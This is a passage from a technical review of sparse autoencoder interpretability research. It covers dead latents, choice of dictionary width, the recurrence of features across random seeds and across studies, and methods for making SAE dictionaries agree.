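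Persistence suggests that many widths recover a core of frequent features, but it does not establish that a canonical dictionary exists. Around 30% of the latents at a width of 4,096 did not persist, and neither group found a width at which the dictionary stops changing. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths in practice. In their tests, the accuracy of a classifier based on a single latent depended on both the width and the dataset, and no width was best for every dataset.

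Ayonrinde and colleagues offer a more principled way to choose dictionary size. They compared SAEs that reconstructed images of handwritten digits equally well and selected the one with the shortest description length. Its latents looked like pen strokes shared by several digits. Wider and sparser SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits, and narrower ones had latents for small fragments. The shortest description length occurred at an intermediate width, whereas minimising L0 would have led to the widest dictionary available. But the best width under this criterion depends on the data and on how much reconstruction error one accepts, so the criterion doesn't establish a canonical width either.

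## Dead and rarely active latents

An SAE's width includes dead latents, which never or almost never fire, so it can overstate how many latents the SAE uses. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 49,000 latents, each with about 80 active per token. Tripling the width raised the dead share from 77.4% to 89.4%, so the number of live latents grew by only 40%, from about 3,700 to 5,200.

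### Why latents die

A latent learns to reconstruct activations only from inputs on which it fires. When its activation is zero, a small change to its encoder weights doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to those weights is zero. If a latent fires on no input, its weights don't change unless another term in the loss changes them.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that many latents are dead before training begins. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the activation vectors and $w$ a latent's encoder row. With all biases at zero, the pre-activation is

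$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu)$$

Only the second term varies between inputs. If the first term is −10 and the second ranges from −4 to 4, the pre-activation never exceeds −6 and the latent never fires. Under TopK, even a latent with positive pre-activations can be dead. With a first term of 3 and the same range for the second, the pre-activation may reach 7, but the latent never fires if $k$ other latents always have pre-activations above 15.

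Simon and colleagues measure the problem by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each activation dimension. If the varying terms follow a normal distribution, the share of latents with no positive pre-activation on $N$ inputs is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),\qquad C=\Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For TopK with $n$ latents, the predicted dead share is about $\Phi(t_k - C/\gamma)$, with $t_k=\Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$. For $\gamma = 5$, $N = 100{,}000$, $n = 8{,}192$ and $k = 64$, the formulas give 20% and 94%. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 with the two dead shares before training.

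Training can revive some of these latents. Those whose pre-activations are positive but too small to make the top K start to fire when the larger pre-activations shrink. Those whose pre-activations are always negative recover only as training moves the SAE's bias toward the mean activation, which can take too long. At high $\gamma$, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after two million training steps. Subtracting the mean from the activations before training directly tests the explanation, and it cut the initial share of dead latents from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. Some layers of protein and genomic models still had dead latents after this step because their activations vary mostly along a few directions.

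### How much dead rates vary

Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with the same width and sparsity on language, vision, protein and genomic models, and the share of dead latents ranged from under 5% to over 95%. They could train SAEs without dead latents for every language model in the study, but for many protein and vision models even the best settings left most latents dead. In the protein model ESM3, the share of dead latents fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones, so SAEs of equal width trained on two of its layers can differ fourfold in their number of live latents.

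Many training recipes add an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the SAE currently misses. With this loss, Naihin and Stambler had almost no dead latents in their main SAEs for the language model Qwen3-8B. Without it, between 61% and 83% of latents were dead in SAEs with a standard encoder at the three layers they tested. One of their modified encoders, which depends less on the length of the activation vector, reduced this to between 28% and 72%. The loss does not always work, and in the worst models in Simon and colleagues' study, at least 75% of latents were dead despite it. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, also used the loss for the small language model Pythia-70M, but 69.3% of the latents in one SAE with $k = 256$ never fired in their evaluation.

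### Samples, windows and firing floors

Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how many tokens are sampled. A latent that fires independently with probability $p$ on each token has probability $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-pN}$, of never firing in a sample of $N$ tokens.

Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, used two tests for dead latents. During training, a latent counted as dead if it had fired on fewer than 5 of the last 256,000 activation vectors, and the procedure then gave it new weights. After training, a latent counted as dead if it never fired on 5,000 held-out tokens. Lim and colleagues required at least 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens. The table gives the calculated probability that each test classifies a latent as dead.

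| Latent fires on | No firing in 5,000 tokens | Fewer than 5 firings in 256,000 | Fewer than 100 firings in 1.31 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 1,000 | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 token in 10,000 | 61% | under 0.1% | under 1% |
| 1 token in 50,000 | 90% | 42% | over 99% |

In real text, a latent's firings cluster in particular documents, so it is more likely to never fire in a sample than these figures suggest. In one of Mendoza-Smith's settings, an average of 0.7% of latents never fired on the 5,000 held-out tokens. When Mendoza-Smith ran one of the SAEs from that setting on 128,000 tokens, every latent fired at least once.

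A test on recent batches also depends on what those batches contain. A latent for a rare programming language can look dead when recent batches contain no code in that language, and the procedure may then overwrite it. The minimum firing count matters most when many latents fire rarely. In Lim and colleagues' SAE with $k = 256$, 69.3% of latents never fired, 9.3% fired between 1 and 99 times, and 21.4% fired at least 100 times. The dead share is therefore 69% if only latents that never fired count as dead, or 79% if the minimum is 100.

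### Two opposite readings of encoder-decoder cosine

Some researchers identify dead latents from the weights alone, using the cosine between a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, treat a high cosine as a sign that a latent is dead. In one of their SAEs for GPT-2 Small, a cluster of latents with cosines around 0.9 corresponded almost exactly to those whose activation never exceeded 3. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, instead count a latent as live if its cosine is above 0.1.

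The difference comes from how the SAEs were trained. Both studies started each latent's encoder row in the same direction as its decoder column, so every cosine began at 1. In Dooms and Wilhelm's SAEs, training moved the two apart in latents that fired, while dead latents stayed close to where they started. Jedryszek and Crook added an L2 penalty, equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, which has a gradient even when a latent never fires. Under plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, each step multiplies a silent latent's encoder row by $1-2\eta\lambda$, so its length shrinks towards zero. A row of length zero has no direction, and the test treats its cosine as zero. The surviving latents formed a cluster with high cosines.

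Applying either test to the other study's SAEs would therefore give the wrong answer. Jedryszek and Crook's own comparison has a related weakness. With $k = 40$, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents passed their test in the SAE with the penalty, but all 16,384 passed in the SAE without it. Any latents in the second SAE that never fired would have passed, because there was no penalty to shrink them. Counting how often each latent fires avoids this problem.

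### Dead latents in the denominator

Suppose a quarter of the latents in each of two SAE dictionaries are dead, and 60% of the live ones have a match. If none of the dead latents match, the shared fraction over all latents is $0.75\times0.60 = 45\%$. If instead both SAEs began from the same weights and the same latents died near their starting values, the dead latents' decoder directions would also match, raising the shared fraction to $45\% + 25\% = 70\%$. In this hypothetical example, the score changes by 25 percentage points while the live latents agree equally well. This could affect SAEs with a common seed, such as those in Gemma Scope.

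Dead latents are unlikely to match between SAEs with different starting weights. Dooms and Wilhelm found that nearly all the latents in their high-cosine cluster had a decoder cosine below 0.2 with every latent in another GPT-2 SAE. Excluding dead latents should therefore raise the shared fraction, as it did for Lim and colleagues. They trained three SAEs with 8,192 latents for each value of $k$, and called a latent stable if its nearest neighbour in each of the other two seeds had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.

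| $k$ | Never fire | Fire at least 100 times | Stable, share of all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.17% | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 69.3% | 21.4% | 3.4% |

At $k = 256$, about 16% of the live latents were stable, nearly five times the share of all latents. If latents needed only one firing to count as live, instead of 100, the same stable latents would make up about 11% of the live ones. Both shares are far below those at smaller $k$, so dead latents explain only part of the drop. Lim and colleagues also replaced the cutoff of 0.7 with one based on chance similarities at each $k$. This raised the share of matches at $k = 256$ to 12.6–15%, while the share at the other values was 65.7–83.5%.

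Excluding dead latents can also lower the shared fraction. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and counted a latent as shared only if encoder and decoder matching agreed and both cosines exceeded 0.7. Excluding dead latents raised the shared fraction from 12.5% to 22.5% with an L2 penalty and aligned starting weights, but lowered it from 4.9% to 2.9% when the encoder and decoder started from separate random weights. If the matching was the same in both calculations, the excluded latents in the second case must have matched more often than the live ones. Some of them may have been working normally, because a latent whose encoder and decoder directions start out unrelated can fire while the cosine between them is still below 0.1.

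A change in the number of live latents can also make an improvement look larger than it is. In Jedryszek and Crook's SAEs for Pythia-70M, the L2 penalty raised the shared fraction among live latents from under 2% to about 35%. At $k = 40$, about 600 of 1,699 latents were shared with the penalty, and at most 330 of 16,384 without it, so much of the increase comes from the smaller denominator. Jedryszek and Crook suspect, but did not test, that an SAE trained with about 1,500 latents and no penalty would learn similar latents.

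If two dictionaries of the same size have different fractions of dead latents, one-to-one matching cannot pair every live latent with another live one. For example, if both have 10,000 latents, with 7,500 live in the first and 5,000 in the second, at most two thirds of the first dictionary's live latents can have a live partner.

Dead latents never enter an active set, so they don't change the overlap between two texts, but they do raise the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of 32 latents from a dictionary of 16,384 have an expected Jaccard overlap of about 0.001. If three quarters of the dictionary is dead, only 4,096 latents can be active, and the expected overlap rises to 0.004.

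### Rare latents

A latent that fires only a few times in a sample counts as live if the threshold is low, but there may be too little data to compare it. Suppose two latents have a true Jaccard overlap of 0.5, and at least one of them fires on $u$ of the sampled tokens. If these tokens are independent, the standard error of the measured overlap is $\sqrt{0.25/u}$. This is 0.016 for 1,000 tokens but 0.16 for ten, so with ten tokens a measured overlap of 0.2 or 0.8 would be unsurprising.

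Searching for the best match favours pairs of rarely active latents that agree by chance. A latent that fires on only one token has an overlap of 1 with any latent in the other dictionary that fires only on that token. Excluding latents below a minimum firing rate removes such matches, but it also removes latents for rare subjects.

On a large sample, two latents that fire independently, each on a share $p$ of tokens, have an expected Jaccard overlap of $p/(2-p)$. This is 0.005 for latents that fire on 1% of tokens and reaches 0.1 only when they fire on 18%. A cutoff of 0.1 is therefore well above chance for rare latents, but very frequent latents can pass it by chance.

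Mendoza-Smith used this cutoff to test whether Expander SAEs learn different latents from ordinary SAEs. Expander SAEs save memory by restricting each decoder direction to $d$ of the 512 activation dimensions. An Expander SAE latent counted as novel if its highest Jaccard overlap with any ordinary SAE latent was below 0.1.

| Comparison with ordinary SAEs | Share of latents counted as novel |
|---|---|
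| Expander SAE, $d = 7$ | 0.85 |
| Expander SAE, $d = 50$ | 0.68 |
| Expander SAE, $d = 200$ | 0.60 |
| Ordinary SAE with a different seed | 0.68 |
| Random firing sets of the same sizes as the Expander latents' | 0.97 to 1.00 |

The novelty of 0.85 at $d = 7$ overstates how much the Expander design changes the dictionary, because two ordinary SAEs that differ only in their seed already have a novelty of 0.68. Only the remaining 0.17 points to an effect of the design. At $d = 50$, the novelty is no higher than between seeds. Most latents miss the cutoff, but they still overlap more than the random sets do. Novel latents also fired less often, with a median firing rate of 0.8% to 1.0%, compared with at least 2.5% for latents whose best overlap exceeded 0.5.

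### Counting latents equally or by use

A shared fraction gives every latent the same weight, however little the SAE uses it. Suppose 1% of latents account for half of the activation energy (the sum of mean squared activations) and all of them match, while only 30% of the others do. The shared fraction is then 31%. If the matching latents among the others account for 30% of the remaining energy, the energy-weighted fraction is 65%. Weighting by energy also excludes dead latents, because a latent that never fires has zero energy.

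Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that measures of a dictionary's interpretability should weight latents by use. Across SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. Misinterpreting one of these latents would distort a large part of many explanations. But Zhang and Wang also found that the latents with the largest shares of activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. If overlap between feature sets is weighted by use, a high score may therefore come mostly from latents that explain little.

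Suvorikova and colleagues found a difference in transport cost between stories about animals and stories about family when they weighted latents by energy. With equal weights, the costs were 1.264 and 1.265, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Both costs were higher than the energy-weighted ones, which suggests that the less active latents corresponded less closely between seeds.

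Weak latents still matter under energy weighting. In the study's 30 larger SAEs, the weakest latents held about 10% of the energy but accounted for 28% to 40% of the transport cost, averaged by model and width. In each SAE, their share of the cost was 2.4 to 4.5 times their share of the energy. Suvorikova and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these shares, and sampling noise may account for some of the cost. Each topic had 768 excerpts of 128 tokens, or about 98,000 positions, so a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would be active about ten times.

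## Whether features recur across random seeds

If an SAE's latents reflect the model, a second SAE trained on the same activations from different starting weights should learn most of them again. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Their main SAEs used TopK, had 32,768 latents and were trained on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They trained every SAE on the same text in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

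Two such SAEs shared 42% of their latents. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Both figures appear in the first version of the paper and in the 2026 conference version. The cosine similarities between matched latents fell into two groups, one for latents with a close counterpart and one for latents whose assigned partner was largely unrelated. Nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same shared fraction.

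Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a counterpart in each run, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would have none, so latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share without a counterpart fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

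The shared fraction fell as the dictionary grew and as $k$ increased, and it rose with longer training. It was roughly constant across the middle layers of Pythia-160M but lower in the early layers and the last layer. In GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement, because absorption increases with longer training and with fewer active latents, and both changes made the SAEs agree more.

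Some latents without a counterpart were still interpretable. On an automatic test of how well a latent's description predicts where it fires, the average score was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many that occurred in only one SAE also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865, although its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single SAE can therefore miss easily understood patterns that another run finds.

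### Reappearance probability in 96 runs

Two runs aren't enough to distinguish a latent that recurs half the time from one that always recurs, so Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They divided that count by 95 to estimate the latent's reappearance probability. They call a latent stable if the estimate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

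The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. This is also the expected share of latents found in one other run, so it can be compared with the 42% in Pythia-160M. The gap could be due to the GPT-2 SAEs being half as wide, reading a different site, or having to match only on decoder directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several SAE designs at the same layer and width. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs.

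| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
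| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Among the TopK SAEs, a higher $k$ improved reconstruction but reduced stability. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explained as much variance as TopK with 80 and had a third as many unstable latents, so the trade-off in the table isn't fixed.

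Width had no consistent effect on the unstable share, unlike in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. In the other seven settings, it rose or fell by less than nine percentage points. Depth mattered more in GPT-2, where the unstable share at the smallest width fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10.

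In the main TopK setting, the share of unstable latents fell early in training and levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. The stable share was still rising slowly, so some latents of intermediate stability were becoming more stable, while a small group remained specific to each run.

### What stable and unstable latents do

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Typical unstable latents responded to words containing "cran" or starting with "Tro", and typical stable ones to reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". From the descriptions alone, the language model GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable, compared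 with 50 expected from guessing.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much stable and unstable latents contribute by separately setting a random sample of each to zero, with four times as many latents in the unstable sample. Given the firing rates, the unstable sample accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations. Removing it still lowered explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable sample lowered it much more. The results were similar when they passed the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. A low shared fraction can therefore overstate how much two SAEs differ in the information they capture, because the latents that don't recur tend to contribute less.

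Stability also distinguished a trained model from an untrained one. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the dictionary training on activations from a GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of cosine cutoffs, few latents were stable and most were unstable. Automatic descriptions of these latents could still score highly, because an untrained model's activations depend on the input tokens, and a latent can track a token or part of a word. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned, and recurrence across seeds adds information.

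### Different directions in a shared subspace

When a latent doesn't recur, the other SAE may have missed its direction entirely or represented the same part of activation space with different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues built a toy model to show how the second case can arise. It has 100 true feature directions in 32 dimensions, arranged as the rows of a matrix

$$W=\begin{bmatrix} D\\ UV\end{bmatrix}$$

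where $D$ has 80 rows that point in unrelated directions. The other 20 rows are the product of a 20 × 2 matrix $U$ and a 2 × 32 matrix $V$. Each of them is a mixture of the two rows of $V$, so all 20 lie in one plane. Every artificial activation vector is the sum of eight randomly chosen rows, of which 1.6 on average come from the plane.

Suppose an input contains two features from the plane, each of length one, at 0 and 40 degrees. Their sum has length 1.88 and points at 20 degrees. Several dictionaries can reconstruct this sum exactly.

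| Latents in the plane | Activations |
|---|---|
| 0° and 40° | 1 and 1 |
| 10° and 30° | 0.95 and 0.95 |
| 20° | 1.88 |

The reconstruction error on this input does not favor the true directions. Other inputs narrow the choice, but with 20 directions in two dimensions, many dictionaries remain almost equally good. The other 80 features have no close substitutes.

The trained SAEs behaved as this argument predicts. Latents for the 80 unrelated directions had a reappearance probability close to 1 and closely matched the true directions. Latents for the 20 directions in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25 and matched less closely, but together they covered similar subspaces in different runs. Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the low reappearance probability. Even with only four latents spread evenly around a plane, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees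 of one of them, which is close enough to pass a cutoff of 0.7. The learned latents must therefore have covered the plane unevenly or had components outside it.

Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the true directions in the plane. They took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent fired and subtracted the contributions of all the other latents. The remainders clustered around the true directions. The method works only if the number of hidden features is known, and using the recovered directions in an SAE did not improve its reconstructions.

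The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the decoder directions of stable and unstable latents, which is roughly the number of dimensions the directions spread over. For groups of equal size, it was 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable latents and about 80% for stable ones. The main axes of one SAE's unstable latents also accounted for a second SAE's unstable latents almost as well as the second SAE's own axes did. But 59% of 768 is about 450 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size contains on average 59% of a direction's squared length, so some agreement between such large subspaces is inevitable.

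Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to identify one SAE's unstable latents from their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on SAEs trained with other seeds. This is better evidence that unstable latents occupy a recognisable region.

Li's method for translating attribution graphs between seeds is a more direct test of whether one dictionary's directions can be rebuilt from another's. It approximates each direction with a weighted sum of at most 32 directions from the other SAE, all with positive weights. Li counted a sum as successful if it was at least as close to the original as a single direction with a cosine of 0.9 would be.

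| Directions needed from the other SAE | Share of decoder directions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 to 4 | 15% |
| 5 to 32 | 36% |
| No successful sum with up to 32 | 29% |

When the other dictionary was randomly rotated, essentially none of the sums succeeded, so the successes reflect real correspondence. About half of the directions had no single close match but could be built from several latents in the other SAE. This supports the idea that separate runs divide the same parts of activation space differently. The encoders corresponded less closely, since 76% of encoder rows in the next layer's SAEs had no successful sum.

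### A mean of 0.80 and a shared fraction of 30%

Song and colleagues were more optimistic, concluding that suitable design and training choices can produce high consistency. They trained seven SAE designs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, and for each design kept the settings that gave the highest agreement between seeds. TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC, the mean decoder cosine under one-to-one matching, of about 0.80.

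A mean of 0.80 can occur with a shared fraction as low as a third, if a third of the matches are perfect and the rest are just below the cutoff of 0.7. For one set of SAEs, Lim and colleagues report both a mean best-match cosine of 0.79 and that 64% of latents had a match of at least 0.7 in both of the other seeds.

Scoring explains only part of the difference between the studies. Song and colleagues list how many matched pairs fell into each range of cosines, and these counts and the mean imply that at least 47% of the pairs exceeded 0.7. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs for Pythia-160M, the average similarity was 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for the others, so the overall mean was below 0.72. Song and colleagues' SAEs did agree more closely, but they were also narrower, were trained on activations from a different site, and used settings chosen for agreement.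 The 30% figure comes from a much larger model, an SAE eight times as wide, and a rule that also requires the encoders to match. The two results are therefore compatible, but neither gives a general level of agreement for SAEs.

The studies conflict on which design is most consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were the most consistent across seeds, and that standard ReLU SAEs did worse because many of their latents fired rarely and matched poorly. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The ranking may depend on how many rarely firing latents each training method produces, but none of these studies tested this.

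### Training length and data order

Agreement also varies widely between studies of nearly the same model and layer. Jedryszek and Crook trained ordinary TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and found a mean best-match cosine of at most 0.32 between seeds, not far above the level for random dictionaries. Lim and colleagues found 0.79 at the same layer with half as many latents. A gap this large must come from how the SAEs were trained or compared, not from the language model.

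Training length is one likely cause. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Li trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same layer. At a strict cutoff of 0.9, the share of latents with a match in another seed's SAE rose throughout training and reached 20% after 200 million activation vectors.

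Li started two runs from identical weights but trained them on the data in different orders, and their overlap fell during training, to 30% by the end. Studies that change only the starting weights therefore probably overestimate how well latents would recur if the data order changed too. Lim and colleagues say that their fixed data order likely contributed to their high cosines. Paulo and Belrose also kept the order fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

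Agreement across seeds seems to require varied data as well as long training. When Li trained SAEs of the same width on repeated passes over a sample of only 12,288 activation vectors, fewer than 0.01% of latents had a match across seeds.

### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents is expensive, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from one. For each latent in their Pythia-70M SAEs with $k = 64$, they computed six statistics:

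- how often it fires
- how strongly it fires when active
- how much the reconstruction worsens without it
- the length of its encoder row
- its encoder bias
- how close it is to its neighbours in the same dictionary, measured by the mean cosine with the ten nearest decoder directions (neighbour crowding)

A simple classifier using all six scored 0.869, meaning it ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 86.9% of the time. Firing frequency alone scored 0.610. Song and colleagues had found that the mean cosine between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. But the two extreme groups contained only 160 of about 16,000 latents, so frequency is much less informative about a typical latent. In GPT-2, frequency alone did no better than guessing.

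Neighbour crowding was the best single predictor of recurrence, with a score of 0.816, and latents with close neighbours were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to learn an isolated direction, while different runs could learn different directions in a crowded region. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts that need many latents in every run.

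A crowded latent might also recur just because a random direction is more likely to land near it. To test this, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other SAE's dictionary, which preserves the angles within it but breaks its correspondence with the first SAE. After the rotation, no match reached a cosine of 0.7. They then labelled the best-matched latents as stable, in the same proportion as before, and crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (0.501). Crowding's predictive power therefore depends on a real correspondence between the two SAEs.

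The activations of stable latents and their best matches had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. The best matches agreed even more closely in the most crowded regions. This is evidence that stable latents in crowded regions match their true counterparts rather than arbitrary neighbours in a shared subspace. It is little evidence about unstable latents, which have no match to check and are the ones that Gerasimov and colleagues explain by shared subspaces.

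The classifier trained on Pythia-70M also worked on other models. It scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M, close to the 0.852 of a classifier trained on Pythia-160M's own labels. On GPT-2, it scored 0.772 when the statistics were rescaled to GPT-2's range and 0.414, worse than guessing, when they were not.

These scores would be lower in practice, for two reasons. The test left out latents that matched in only one of the other two seeds, which are probably the hardest to classify. The labels are also rough, since a latent with an 80% chance of recurring in each run has a 64% chance of matching in both. But using five seeds instead of three did not weaken the result.

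### Ways to make runs agree

**Weight penalties.** Jedryszek and Crook's L2 penalty on the weights raised the mean best-match cosine among live latents from at most 0.32 to about 0.7, but roughly 90% of latents died. They also steered the model with individual latents and asked a language model to judge whether the output had moved towards the latent's described concept. The success rate was 13.0% with the penalty and 6.3% without. The 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE because they had no valid description. Counting them as failures would reduce it to 8%.

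**Aligned training.** Mutual Feature Regularization, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains several SAEs at once and encourages them to learn similar features. This multiplies the compute needed for training. Agreement between SAEs trained this way is also weak evidence that the features are real, because the training itself encourages agreement. Comparing these SAEs with a separately trained one would be a fairer test.

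**Ordered dictionaries.** Ordering the latents makes them no longer interchangeable. HierarchicalTopK applies a similar idea to the active latents by training one dictionary to work at several values of $k$. In the GPT-2 comparison, it reduced the unstable share from 9.8% to 2.8%, and explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876.

**Archetypal dictionaries** restrict decoder directions by tying them to reference points derived from the training data. Fel and colleagues developed the method for vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text but could not get competitive reconstructions.

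**Reweighting the error.** The usual loss gives little weight to directions along which activations vary little, so training may leave latents there poorly determined. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the squared length of the reconstruction error $r$ with

$$r^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\lambda$ is a small constant. At $\alpha = 0$, this is the ordinary squared error, and a higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to low-variance directions. Raising $\alpha$ could reduce instability, but it made reconstruction much worse.

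**Pooling over seeds.** Gerasimov and colleagues also combined the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE of the original size from the latents with the highest reappearance probability. After brief training on about two million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as the original and had fewer unstable latents. An SAE built from the latents with the lowest reappearance probability did worse than one trained for the same time from random weights. On standard quality tests, the pooled SAE did slightly better at detecting concepts with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly worse on two tests of targeted interventions.

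The main drawback of pooling is having to train several SAEs to produce one. Even then, some of the selected latents became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction and are not just noise.

An SAE's encoder computes all activations in a single step, which limits how well it can choose among overlapping latents. Sparse coding instead searches for the best combination of latents for each input, which takes more computation. The matching-pursuit design that Choi and colleagues tested uses such a search. Its directions agreed better across seeds than its activations did, so it may suit studies that need reproducible directions better than studies that compare sets of active latents.

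### Three explanations for the disagreement

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a list of the features the model really uses. They argue that runs differ because the loss function has many local optima, and each run settles on a different solution. In support, they note that wider SAEs and larger models had lower overlap. Their conclusion fits the latents that never recurred in nine runs, but it doesn't explain why so many others recurred almost every time.

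Song and colleagues see inconsistency as a problem that better training can largely solve. Longer training and suitable settings do make a large difference. They also cite a theorem under which two dictionaries must be the same apart from the order and scale of their latents. It assumes near-perfect reconstruction with exactly $k$ active latents out of $n$, and data that include a specific set of

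$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

combinations. For $n = 16$ and $k = 3$, as in their own test on artificial data, this is 940,800 combinations, but the test used only 50,000 samples. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the number exceeds $10^{360}$. Dictionaries can agree without meeting these conditions, but the theorem can't guarantee it for SAEs trained on language models. The plateau at 8% unstable latents also suggests that longer training alone is not enough.

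Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between seeds to SAEs learning different sets of directions for the same subspace. The best evidence for this is Li's finding that about half of the directions can be rebuilt from several latents in another SAE. But 29% of the directions could not be rebuilt from up to 32 latents, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that their explanation covers every unstable latent.

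These explanations can apply to different latents in the same dictionary. If runs learn different directions within a shared subspace, researchers should compare groups of latents or whole subspaces. If the SAEs were undertrained, comparing individual latents may be enough after longer training.

Agreement between seeds is also an imperfect guide to whether an SAE has found the right features. In another test on artificial data, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 true directions. The SAEs recovered the true directions with a mean cosine of 0.95, but agreed with each other at only 0.77. Part of the gap arises because the recovery score uses only the 80 best-matching latents, while the agreement score also includes the other 80. SAEs can also agree on the wrong features because they share a bias. Dorrell showed that the L1 penalty favours splitting and absorption,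 so SAEs trained with it could learn the same split latents across seeds.

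## Comparing features across layers

It can make sense to compare decoder directions from neighbouring layers because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. If $x^{(l)}$ is the stream after layer $l$, and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are the outputs of that layer's attention module and MLP, then

$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Anything in the stream therefore stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

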